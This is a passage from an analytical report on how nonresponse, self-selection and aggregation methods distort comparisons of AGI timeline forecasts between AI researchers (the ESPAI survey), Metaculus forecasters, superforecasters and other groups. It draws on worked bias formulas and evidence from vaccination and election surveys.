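# Nonresponse, self-selection and aggregation in comparisons of AGI timelines between communities

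## How the AGI timelines of different communities are measured and compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match or outperform people at most or all kinds of work, although definitions vary. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will exist. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about their timelines since at least 2009, and forecasting websites, teams of forecasters and individual commentators now publish their own. The forecast dates differ between communities, sometimes by decades. Readers naturally interpret the difference between two communities' dates, called the timeline gap, as a difference in what the communities believe.

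*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical comparison. It reports the October 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The combined forecast of the 2,778 participants gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The paper compares this date with those from Metaculus, a public forecasting website (2039 as of 2023, 2031 as of 2025), and Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong track records (2043). It also lists "AI safety experts", with dates of 2040 and 2060. If the 2023 figures are taken at face value, forecasters expected AGI four to eight years sooner than AI researchers did.

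Most of these figures come from a literature review by the research group Epoch AI, which recorded the Metaculus date of 2039 on 11 October 2022, a year before the researchers answered ESPAI. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus date moved from mid-2057 in mid-2022 to October 2031 in mid-2023. Comparing readings taken within a few months of each other in 2023 gives a gap of about sixteen years between Metaculus and the researchers, twice the printed figure. The "AI safety experts" are two individuals, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, whose dates are twenty years apart.

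### What a timeline forecast contains

A full AGI forecast is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives for each year *t* the probability *F*(*t*) that AGI has arrived by then. It is usually summarised by the years at which it reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% year is the median, which is most often quoted as a group's "timeline". In ESPAI 2023, the combined curve for human-level AI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so the median was 24 years away, but the forecast also gave a 10% chance of arrival within four years.

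A forecaster's cumulative probability curve for AGI need not reach 100%, or even 90%. Two of the eight forecasters in Samotsvety (2023) gave no year by which AGI was 90% likely, because they thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that some catastrophe would prevent it from ever arriving.

A gap between two curves has no single size. One can measure it sideways, as the number of years between the dates at which each curve reaches a given probability, or vertically, as the difference in probability at a given year. Epoch AI's review allows both:

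| Forecast | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 | 40% | 74% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 | 60% | 89% |

Metaculus's date is four years earlier than the researchers' at the 10% point and twenty years earlier at the 50% point, but 45 years later at the 90% point. The two curves cross somewhere after 2100, so which community has the "shorter timeline" depends on the probability at which they are compared. The small gap at the early end is harder to dismiss than the differences at the far end, which deserves the least trust because Epoch AI filled in missing values by fitting a smooth curve to the known ones and warns that the fit will miss some of what respondents believed.

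### What respondents forecast, and in what format

ESPAI asks about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

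The 1,714 researchers who answered on HLMI produced the 2047 date, while the 774 who answered on FAOL produced 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also note that the FAOL respondents had first considered four specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The 69-year gap within this one community is several times larger than the gaps between communities described at the start of this comparison.

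The format of a question also affects forecasts, even when its content stays the same. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI reached each. The other half received fixed horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability of HLMI by each. The 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. Because the formats were assigned at random, differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The headline date of 2047 combines both formats. Taken separately, they put the AI researchers' 2023 forecast either one year or eighteen years later than the 2039 that Grace and colleagues give for Metaculus.

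A fair comparison between communities has to hold all of this fixed, and existing comparisons generally do not. The Metaculus question requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine, and that has robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Samotsvety's forecasters considered a Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts, with no robotics requirement. The overview in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, nevertheless lists the two forecasts as using the same definition.

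### The communities and how people come to be in them

Published AI researchers are the community with the clearest boundary. For ESPAI 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five major conferences or in one journal, found email addresses for 92% of them, and wrote to 20,066 people. About 15% of the people it reached responded. Because this list exists, researchers can at least try to compare those who responded with those who did not.

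Anyone may register and forecast on Metaculus, so there is no list of invited people from which to compute a response rate. The site scores participants on their accuracy and combines their predictions into one. Epoch AI's October 2022 reading was based on 314 forecasters. By 6 December 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and the current estimate was 15 April 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimate in February 2026 was 2033. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the people who forecast on this question are unusually interested in AI.

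People qualify as superforecasters through a record of accuracy on short-run questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts in a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports median AI timelines of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts, but only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who also have strong records, based its AGI estimate on the eight members who took part. The team warned that those who joined the discussion may have been the members who find AI important.

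Comparisons mostly represent people who work on AI safety or worry about AI risk through well-known individuals, as the ESPAI paper does with Cotra and Karnofsky. They represent the heads of AI companies in the same way. These company heads tend to put AGI two to five years away, and 80,000 Hours notes that they see unreleased systems before anyone else and also need to raise money. Nobody has drawn a sample of either group, so a claim about "what AI safety people think" can reflect only the views of those who happened to publish a date.

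Economists, policy researchers and the general public seldom produce AGI dates unprompted, so their estimates come from panels that give several groups the same questionnaire. The most recent large example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The experts, who included AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, gave a median of 2050, while superforecasters gave 2047. In the 2022 tournament, experts had given the earlier date. The definition of AGI and the make-up of the expert group both changed in between, so the reversal alone doesn't show which group changed its view.

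These groups do seem to differ on questions that have since been resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several of them with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to expect real differences in belief about AGI as well, though it doesn't show how large they are.

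### From private belief to published date

Turning the views of a community's members into the AGI year that appears in a headline takes half a dozen decisions, each of which can change the result.

Survey organisers first have to define the community. "AI researchers" meant authors at two conferences in ESPAI 2022 and at six venues in 2023. This change appears to have made little difference, since authors from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, held very similar opinions to the full sample. Organisers then have to reach people, through a mailing list, a personal invitation or an open website. Only some of those reached respond, and their reasons for responding or not may be related to AGI. The wording and format of the questions then affect the answers, as described above.

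An analyst has to combine individual forecasts into one. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves. Samotsvety averaged its members' 50% years and got 2041. The ESPAI paper gives 2043, which is Epoch AI's figure for the same eight people. Epoch AI converted their answers into curves and combined them using an average that works on odds instead of probabilities. The two-year difference is half of the four-year gap between Samotsvety and the researchers in the original comparison.

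The gap between communities also depends on which summary statistic is reported. 80,000 Hours summarises each community by the year by which it gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. On that measure, the date for the researchers of 2023 (about 2032) is about five years later than the date for the Metaculus forecasters of January 2025 (2027). The medians for the same two groups, 2047 and 2031, are sixteen years apart.

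In its 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% for the first question and, for the second, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the ordinary 50% year, the kind ESPAI reports, must be later. It is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), or about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the experts' two dates. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but the adjustment of about seven years is more than double the three-year gap between experts and superforecasters on the same panel.

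A comparison can deal with wording by asking everyone the same question in the same format. Recruitment, nonresponse and the method of combining answers are harder to equalise, because different communities have to be reached in different ways. Differences in these steps could create a gap between communities with similar views, hide a real gap, or make a small one look like a fundamental disagreement. Disagreement within each group makes comparison harder still. The years by which Samotsvety's eight forecasters each gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, which includes the AI researchers' figure of 2047. Interpreting a published gap therefore requires estimating how much of it would remain if both communities had been sampled, and their answers combined, in the same way.

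## How nonresponse and self-selection distort a difference between groups

When only part of a community answers a survey, the average answer of the respondents can differ from the average of the whole community. Statisticians call this difference nonresponse bias, and for any question with a numerical answer it equals

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*y*₁ − *y*₀)

Here *r* is the response rate, *y*₁ is the respondents' mean answer, and *y*₀ is the mean answer that the nonrespondents would have given. If the question asks for the number of years until AGI, a negative bias makes the community seem to expect AGI sooner than it does. The bias depends on both the response rate and the difference between the two means, so it is zero at a response rate of 5% if the means are equal, but four years at a response rate of 80% if they are 20 years apart.

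Another formula gives the bias to expect from what makes people respond:

bias = Cov(*p*, *y*) ÷ *p̄*

Each person has an answer *y* and a response propensity *p*, the probability that they would respond if invited. The average propensity in the community, *p̄*, is also its expected response rate. The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), measures whether propensity and answer rise and fall together. It is negative if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond, and zero if propensity and answer are unrelated. Because the formula divides by *p̄*, a given covariance biases the result more when few people respond. The formula also applies to uninvited participants, such as volunteer forecasters, if *p* is the probability of taking part.

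Both formulas are for means, but published timelines are usually medians. The formulas still apply to the share of a community that expects AGI before a given year, since a share is a mean of ones and zeros. They also apply to a community's average probability for a given year, including every point on the averaged curves that ESPAI reports.

### How bias in one group changes a gap

Suppose 10% of the people in group A are concerned about AI. These people expect AGI in 10 years on average, and 30% of them respond to a survey. The other 90% expect AGI in 30 years, and 10% of them respond. The true mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 years. Out of every 1,000 people invited, 30 concerned people and 90 others respond. Concerned people make up a quarter of the sample, so the sample mean is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 years.

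Both formulas give this bias of −3 years. The overall response rate is 12% and the nonrespondents' mean is about 28.4 years, so the bias is 0.88 × (25 − 28.4). The covariance is −0.36, and −0.36 ÷ 0.12 is also −3. The median is 30 years in both the group and the sample only because the example allows just two answers. If opinions were spread more evenly, the sample's larger share of concerned respondents would lower its median too.

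Now compare group A with a group B whose sample has no bias:

| True mean of group B | True gap (B minus A) | Reported gap | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 years | 0 years | 3 years | Creates a gap |
| 25 years | −3 years | 0 years | Hides a gap |
| 30 years | 2 years | 5 years | Enlarges a gap |

The error in the gap is the difference between the two groups' biases, which is three years in every row. If group B's sample also had a bias of −3 years, the errors would cancel and the reported gap would be correct, even though both reported means would be wrong. If group B's bias were +3 years, the error in the gap would be six years. Two groups are therefore comparable when the link between a person's timeline and their willingness to respond is equally strong in both, which similar response rates do not guarantee.

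### What the responses alone can prove

Since 1989 the economist Charles Manski has studied what a survey can establish if the analyst assumes nothing about the people who did not respond. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the argument, which is short. Let *F* be the share of respondents who expect AGI before some date, and *G* the unknown share of nonrespondents who do. The share in the whole population is then

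*r* × *F* + (1 − *r*) × *G*

Since *G* could be anything from 0 to 1, the population share must lie between *r* × *F* and *r* × *F* + 1 − *r*. If the response rate is 15%, roughly that of ESPAI in 2023, and half of the respondents expect AGI by a given date, the share of the population that expects it by then could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because its width is the fraction of people who did not respond.

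These responses also cannot bound the population's median date. If every nonrespondent expected AGI next year, the median would be next year, and if every nonrespondent thought AGI would never come, there would be no median date. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that the same reasoning gives limits for medians and other quantiles. The limits for the median are informative only if more than half of the population responds. At a response rate of 80%, the population median must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of respondents' dates. The mean date has no upper limit at any response rate below 100%, since one nonrespondent could name a year arbitrarily far away.

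When two groups are compared, the uncertainty from nonresponse in each group adds up. Suppose both groups have a response rate of 15%, and the share expecting AGI by 2040 is 40 percentage points higher among group A's respondents than among group B's. Across the full groups, the share could be anywhere from 79 points higher in group B to 91 points higher in group A (0.15 × 40, plus or minus 85). If both response rates were one half or less, the survey could not prove that group A has the larger share, whatever the respondents answered. If both were 80%, a difference of more than 25 points among respondents would prove it.

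These limits show what could be proved, but they are a poor guide to the likely size of the bias. The population share reaches 7.5% or 92.5% only if all the nonrespondents fall on the same side of a date that divides the respondents in half, and nobody has a reason to expect that. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski replies that any narrower range depends on an assumption about nonrespondents, which researchers should state openly. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that researchers usually cannot test that assumption with the data.

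An election poll shows how much of the precision in a survey result can come from the assumption. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, reanalysed a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which 1,532 voters responded out of more than 113,000 called (1.4%). Among respondents who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. The results under different assumptions were:

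| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimated support for Trump |
|---|---|
| The same preferences as respondents | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| Support for Trump up to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% ± 5.1 |
| Support for Trump between 30% and 70% | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |

An analyst can treat AGI surveys in the same way. Suppose the response rate is 15%, and the share of nonrespondents who expect AGI by a given year is within 10 points of the respondents' share. If half of the respondents expect AGI by then, the population share lies between 41.5% and 58.5%. If the same assumptions hold for two groups, nonresponse could create a difference of up to 17 points between them. Without the 10-point limit, the range for the population share would be 7.5% to 92.5%. The narrower range is far more useful, but it is only as believable as that limit.

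### When a low response rate goes with bias

Survey researchers can measure nonresponse bias when they have independent information about the people who did not respond. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected 959 such measurements from 59 surveys and found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias of its estimates. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), a post on the survey methodologist James Wagner's blog, describes a reanalysis by Brick and Tourangeau. They pointed out that the estimates were clustered within surveys, and gave each survey one overall bias score instead. Their results depended somewhat on how they calculated the score. The weak correlation therefore applies to individual estimates, and it is less clear how strongly response rates predict a survey's average bias.

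The covariance formula explains why individual estimates vary so much in their bias. A survey has roughly one response rate but many questions, and the answers to some of them are much more closely related to willingness to respond. According to the Pew Research Center, polls with low response rates are substantially biased on volunteering but not on party affiliation or religion. Telephone polls overstated by about 16 percentage points the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year, apparently because people who join organisations are also more likely to answer surveys.

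Seeking more responses does not reliably help either. The National Academies, citing Groves (2006) among others, found no proof that efforts to raise a survey's response rate automatically reduce its bias, and warned that extraordinary efforts may increase it for some estimates. In the example of group A, suppose reminders raise the response rate from 30% to 60% among concerned people but only from 10% to 12% among others. The overall response rate rises from 12% to about 17%, but the sample mean falls from 25 years to about 23, further from the true mean of 28.

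Interest in the topic is the most obvious source of a covariance in AGI surveys. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested its effect on who takes part by sending surveys on five topics to samples from five populations with known connections to those topics, and varying the payment offered. They tested the predictions that people respond more often when a topic interests them, that payment weakens this tendency, and that the tendency biases important results. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites this experiment and two related studies for the claim that interest raises participation.

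People who are interested in AI do not necessarily expect AGI soon, however. Someone who considers AGI a distant fantasy may be just as keen to say so as someone who expects it in five years. If both kinds of people respond more often than the indifferent majority, the sample will exaggerate disagreement within the group, but its mean may be about right. Researchers therefore have to check the direction of the bias for each community. If the prediction about payment is correct, paying one community's respondents but not another's would also be enough to bias the two samples differently.

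### Why a large sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the covariance formula so that the quality and quantity of the data appear separately:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

The first term, *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. The symbol *f* stands for the fraction of the population in the data, and *σ* for the standard deviation of the population's answers, which measures how widely people disagree. The equation is exact for any sample mean, however the sample came about, as long as people report their answers truthfully.

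Even a very small correlation between people's views and whether they report them can make a large sample inaccurate. From a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between supporting Trump and reporting that support was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those of 400 people drawn at random. The correlation in the example of group A is much stronger, about −0.18, and the standard deviation is six years if everyone answers exactly 10 or 30. The resulting error of three years is typical of a random sample of four members, and it stays the same if the group is ten times as large and ten times as many people respond.

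Researchers could test this on real surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. The Census Bureau reached about 75,000 every two weeks by text message and email. The polling company Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people at a time, but it had recruited them by post from a random sample of addresses and provided tablets to those without internet access. By May 2021 the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 too high. The Ipsos survey was about 4 points too high, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

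Reweighting did not correct the errors in the two large surveys. The Facebook survey did not adjust for education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, but its results were still far off. Such adjustments work only if respondents and nonrespondents within each category hold the same views. In the example of group A, reweighting would recover the true mean if the analyst knew who was concerned about AI, but lists of a community's members seldom contain that information.

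A probability sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined a telephone survey in India that used random sampling and had a response rate of 55%. Its estimates of vaccination were 14 points too high on average, while the Ipsos survey, with a response rate of 50%, was off by little more than one point. Errors also don't necessarily cancel across surveys. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate and found significant errors in 29 of them, 24 of which were overestimates. But seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate, so a correction that works for one round of a survey may be wrong for the next.

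Yang and colleagues also asked whether a biased survey can still measure a difference between groups, which is the question that matters most for timeline gaps. They compared the American Facebook survey's figures for women and men with official records. The survey typically overstated overall vaccination by 18 points but was only 3 points off on the difference between the sexes, because most of the bias was common to both and cancelled out.

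This is the best evidence that comparisons can still be useful when samples are biased, but it provides only limited support for comparisons of AGI timelines. The true difference between the sexes was only about 7 points, so an error of 3 points was about as serious, relative to the quantity being measured, as an error of 18 points in a vaccination rate of around 40%. The women and men also came through the same website and answered the same survey. AI researchers receive an emailed invitation, while forecasters seek out a question on a website, and the two groups don't answer the same survey, so there is less reason to expect their biases to be equal.

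The survey estimated changes over time even more accurately, and its estimate of the weekly change in vaccination was typically off by less than one percentage point. But because small errors in the same direction accumulate, the error in the overall rate grew from a few points in January to 17 points by mid-May.

### Selection into the community

Selection into the sample causes a survey to misdescribe a community, but beliefs about AGI can also affect who joins the community. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has a stronger reason to work on AI safety than someone who expects it in fifty, and a researcher who considers the subject overblown is unlikely to move into the field. If everyone working on AI safety answered a survey, there would be no nonresponse bias, and their early dates would correctly describe what people in AI safety believe.

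Because people select themselves into a community, a difference in timelines between members and non-members doesn't show that membership, or the expertise that comes with it, caused the difference, though readers often infer this. Suppose 1,000 people all answer a survey, and 200 expect AGI in 10 years while 800 expect it in 30. Half of the 200 and 5% of the 800 join a community concerned with AGI, and nobody changes their mind after joining. The community's 140 members then have a mean timeline of about 16 years, compared with about 28 years for the 860 people outside it. This 12-year gap is a real difference between the groups, but it comes entirely from who joined.

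To measure the effect of membership, we would need to know what members would have believed had they never joined, and what everyone else would believe if they joined. Manski treats a medical version of this problem as another case of missing data, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. The same worst-case bounds apply. In the example, 100 of the 140 members expect AGI within 10 years. The data are consistent with anywhere from 100 to 960 people expecting AGI that soon if all 1,000 had joined.

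Random assignment would solve the problem, since it would make members and non-members alike on average before they joined, but people choose their own professions and interests. A more practical approach would be to record people's timelines before they enter a field and again some years later. This would separate the beliefs they brought with them from those they formed afterwards. Researchers would also need to survey a similar group who never joined, to measure how much opinions had shifted everywhere in the meantime.

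Whether self-selection is an error depends on the claim being made. Forecasts from volunteers on a website fully cover the people who chose to forecast AGI there, but they are a self-selected sample if used to describe forecasters in general. Selection into a field and selection into publishing a forecast can also act together. If people with early timelines are more likely to enter AI safety, and those with the earliest timelines are the most likely to publish a date, the published dates will exaggerate a difference that already existed between AI safety and other fields. Better sampling could remove the exaggeration, but the remaining difference would not show whether working on AI safety leads people to expect AGI sooner.

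## Surveys of invited AI researchers and the checks on who answered

AI Impacts has published several checks on who answered ESPAI, along with enough detail about recruitment to test some of them.

### How ESPAI recruits researchers

The six venues for the 2023 round were the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts listed about 21,800 of their authors and put the email addresses it found in random order. In early October it announced the survey to everyone on this list. It then sent each person an invitation with a private link, followed by at least four reminders. Most people had nine days to respond before the survey closed on 24 October. The figures that Grace and colleagues give for each stage are:

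| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Email address found | 20,066 | – |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

About 15,700 people with working addresses gave no answers, and only 492 of them had opened the survey. Some of the rest presumably read the invitation and decided against it, while others may never have noticed it. AI Impacts cannot tell the two groups apart, and the distinction matters because overlooking an email has little to do with a person's views on AI.

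The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It named some of the organisers and their affiliations (AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn) and linked to earlier rounds. Researchers could tell from this wording that the survey was about timelines, though not that it asked about human extinction. Those who follow AI progress closely, or are tired of predictions about it, could therefore decide whether to take part for reasons closely related to when they expect HLMI.

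AI Impacts offered respondents $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey it estimated would take about 16 minutes. It says it tested the effect of payment beforehand by putting the first 1,003 addresses on the randomly ordered list in a paid pilot group and the next 1,003 in an unpaid one. After four days the paid group's response rate was higher, and AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Grace and colleagues call the difference substantial but do not give either rate.

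The two response rates would show how much payment raises participation, but testing whether it reduces bias would require comparing the groups' forecasts. If payment draws in researchers who have little interest in the topic, and these researchers expect HLMI later, the paid group should give later dates. The pilot was probably too small to detect this difference. At a response rate of 10%, each group would have had only about 100 respondents, and AI Impacts asked only some of them the HLMI question.

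Earlier rounds followed much the same procedure. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 people, a rate of 17%. They came from a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. Only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a response to criticisms of the survey's methods by ESPAI's leader, Katja Grace, says the response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. Grace wrote the FAQ after the paper on the 2023 round came out in October 2025, and it still describes the 2024 results as "coming soon".

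The FAQ also reports that the 2022 response rate was 8% to 9% before AI Impacts sent repeated reminders and about 17% afterwards, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after a reminder. Late respondents may resemble nonrespondents more than early respondents do, so comparing the two groups' HLMI dates would be an easy, if rough, way to check the direction of any bias.

### How respondents differed from nonrespondents

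In 2023 AI Impacts drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about them. It compared their gender, region, number of citations, the year they began their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Grace and colleagues express some of the differences relative to nonrespondents and others relative to the overall response rate. Converting them all into approximate response rates makes them easier to compare:

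| Group | Reported difference | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |
| Everyone | – | 15% |

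The paper concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. That seems generous, since three of the groups in the table responded about a third less often than average, though some of the ratios are imprecise. Women made up only about one in ten of the two samples, so the 66% figure is based on roughly 30 female respondents. Its 95% confidence interval would run from below 50% to about 100%.

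Unequal response rates bias the HLMI date only if the groups also expect HLMI at different times. Grace and colleagues found one clear difference of this kind: respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Since people in Asia were also less likely to respond, the survey's date should be slightly too late. The size of the correction follows from three numbers:

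1. Of the 1,609 respondents in the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624 had studied in Asia, which is 38.8%.
2. If Asian graduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, they make up 38.8 ÷ 0.84 = 46.2% of the people invited.
3. Raising their share by 7.4 percentage points moves the average date by 0.074 × 11 = 0.8 years.

The survey's date of 2047 would become about 2046. This result is approximate because the calculation treats the combined date as an average of the groups' dates, when it is the midpoint of an average curve. The calculation also assumes that Asian graduates who did not respond hold the same views as those who did.

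The correction also assumes that living in Asia is equivalent to having studied there. The paper's response rate is for people in Asia, while the 11-year difference is for people who took their first degree there, many of whom now work elsewhere. The FAQ, unlike the paper, applies the 84% to people who studied in Asia. However, the correction is not very sensitive to the 84% figure. If people who studied in Asia were only 60% as likely to respond as the average researcher, the date would move by just under three years.

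The shortage of industry researchers could also make ESPAI's date too late, if people in industry expect HLMI sooner than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI which automates AI research would lead to explosive growth, but most industry researchers do not work at the leading companies. Suppose that 30% of the people invited worked in industry and expected HLMI ten years earlier than the academics. Their low response rate would then make the survey's date about one year too late. Both numbers are invented to give an idea of the scale.

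For most other characteristics, Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship with HLMI dates, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Their graphs of HLMI forecasts by citation count and by years in the field each cover only a little over 200 people, divided into four groups. Individual forecasts vary so much that a difference of several years between groups of about 50 could easily go undetected.

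Like any reweighting, such corrections miss differences of opinion within each category. If the forecasts of respondents and nonrespondents differed by ten years in every demographic category, the mean would be off by 85% of that, or 8.5 years, and the comparison with nonrespondents would look the same.

### Whether people concerned about AI risk answer more often

The most common criticism of ESPAI is that people who worry about AI risk are more likely to answer it. Critics suspect that AI Impacts' links to the AI safety community attract such respondents and inflate the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. If these respondents also expect HLMI early, their overrepresentation would make the survey's date of 2047 earlier than the one AI researchers in general would give.

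A bias of this kind would mean that the true gap between researchers and Metaculus forecasters is larger than the reported one, so it would not help to explain why the forecasters give earlier dates. For nonresponse to account for the whole sixteen-year gap of 2023, researchers who did not answer would have to expect HLMI about 19 years earlier, on average, than those who did (16 ÷ 0.85).

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace agrees that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says that a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But she thinks they are too few to matter much, and offers several pieces of evidence.

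In the 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which asked when the job of AI researcher would be automatable, still had a response rate of 90%. Grace argues that if researchers who dismiss AI risk were avoiding the survey, more of them would also have quit on reaching the questions about extinction.

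The low dropout rate rules out a large bias from people leaving in the middle. AI Impacts also discarded up to 8% of the answers about when milestones would be reached, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, but this loss is also small. The dropout rate is much weaker evidence about the people who never started, because only 3% of nonrespondents opened the survey, and anyone who did start had been promised $50, which was a reason to continue. The low rate also applies only to 2023. In 2022, more than a quarter of respondents failed to finish.

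Grace also doubts that many people recognise the organisers. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were 8% to 9% for every combination of logos. They varied more between affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense to Grace. The invitations also differed in other ways, and Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. Still, the results are some evidence that the AI Impacts name does not bring in large numbers of concerned researchers.

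Authors at the four venues added in 2023 were less likely to have taken the survey before, but their combined HLMI date was within about three months of the date from authors at the original two venues. Familiarity with ESPAI therefore seems to have had little effect on the result.

#### How much respondents had thought about the subject

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive and about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing, and 10.3% about the social impacts. Grace and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people with an ideological interest in the future of AI were not a large share of respondents.

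A calculation supports this for the most interested people. The 7.6% amounts to about 210 respondents. If every such person on the invitation list answered, they would make up only about 1% of the list. If they also expected HLMI 20 years sooner than everyone else, the sample mean would be only about 1.3 years too early.

But "a great deal" is only the highest of five answers, and the survey illustrated it with "has been a particular interest of mine". The next answer, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views, and they may well be keener than average to take a survey about the future of AI. One table in the paper implies that about 40% of respondents chose one of the top two answers on social impacts. If the figure for timing were similar, and these people were twice as likely as everyone else to respond and expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else did,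 the sample mean would be about 1.5 years too early.

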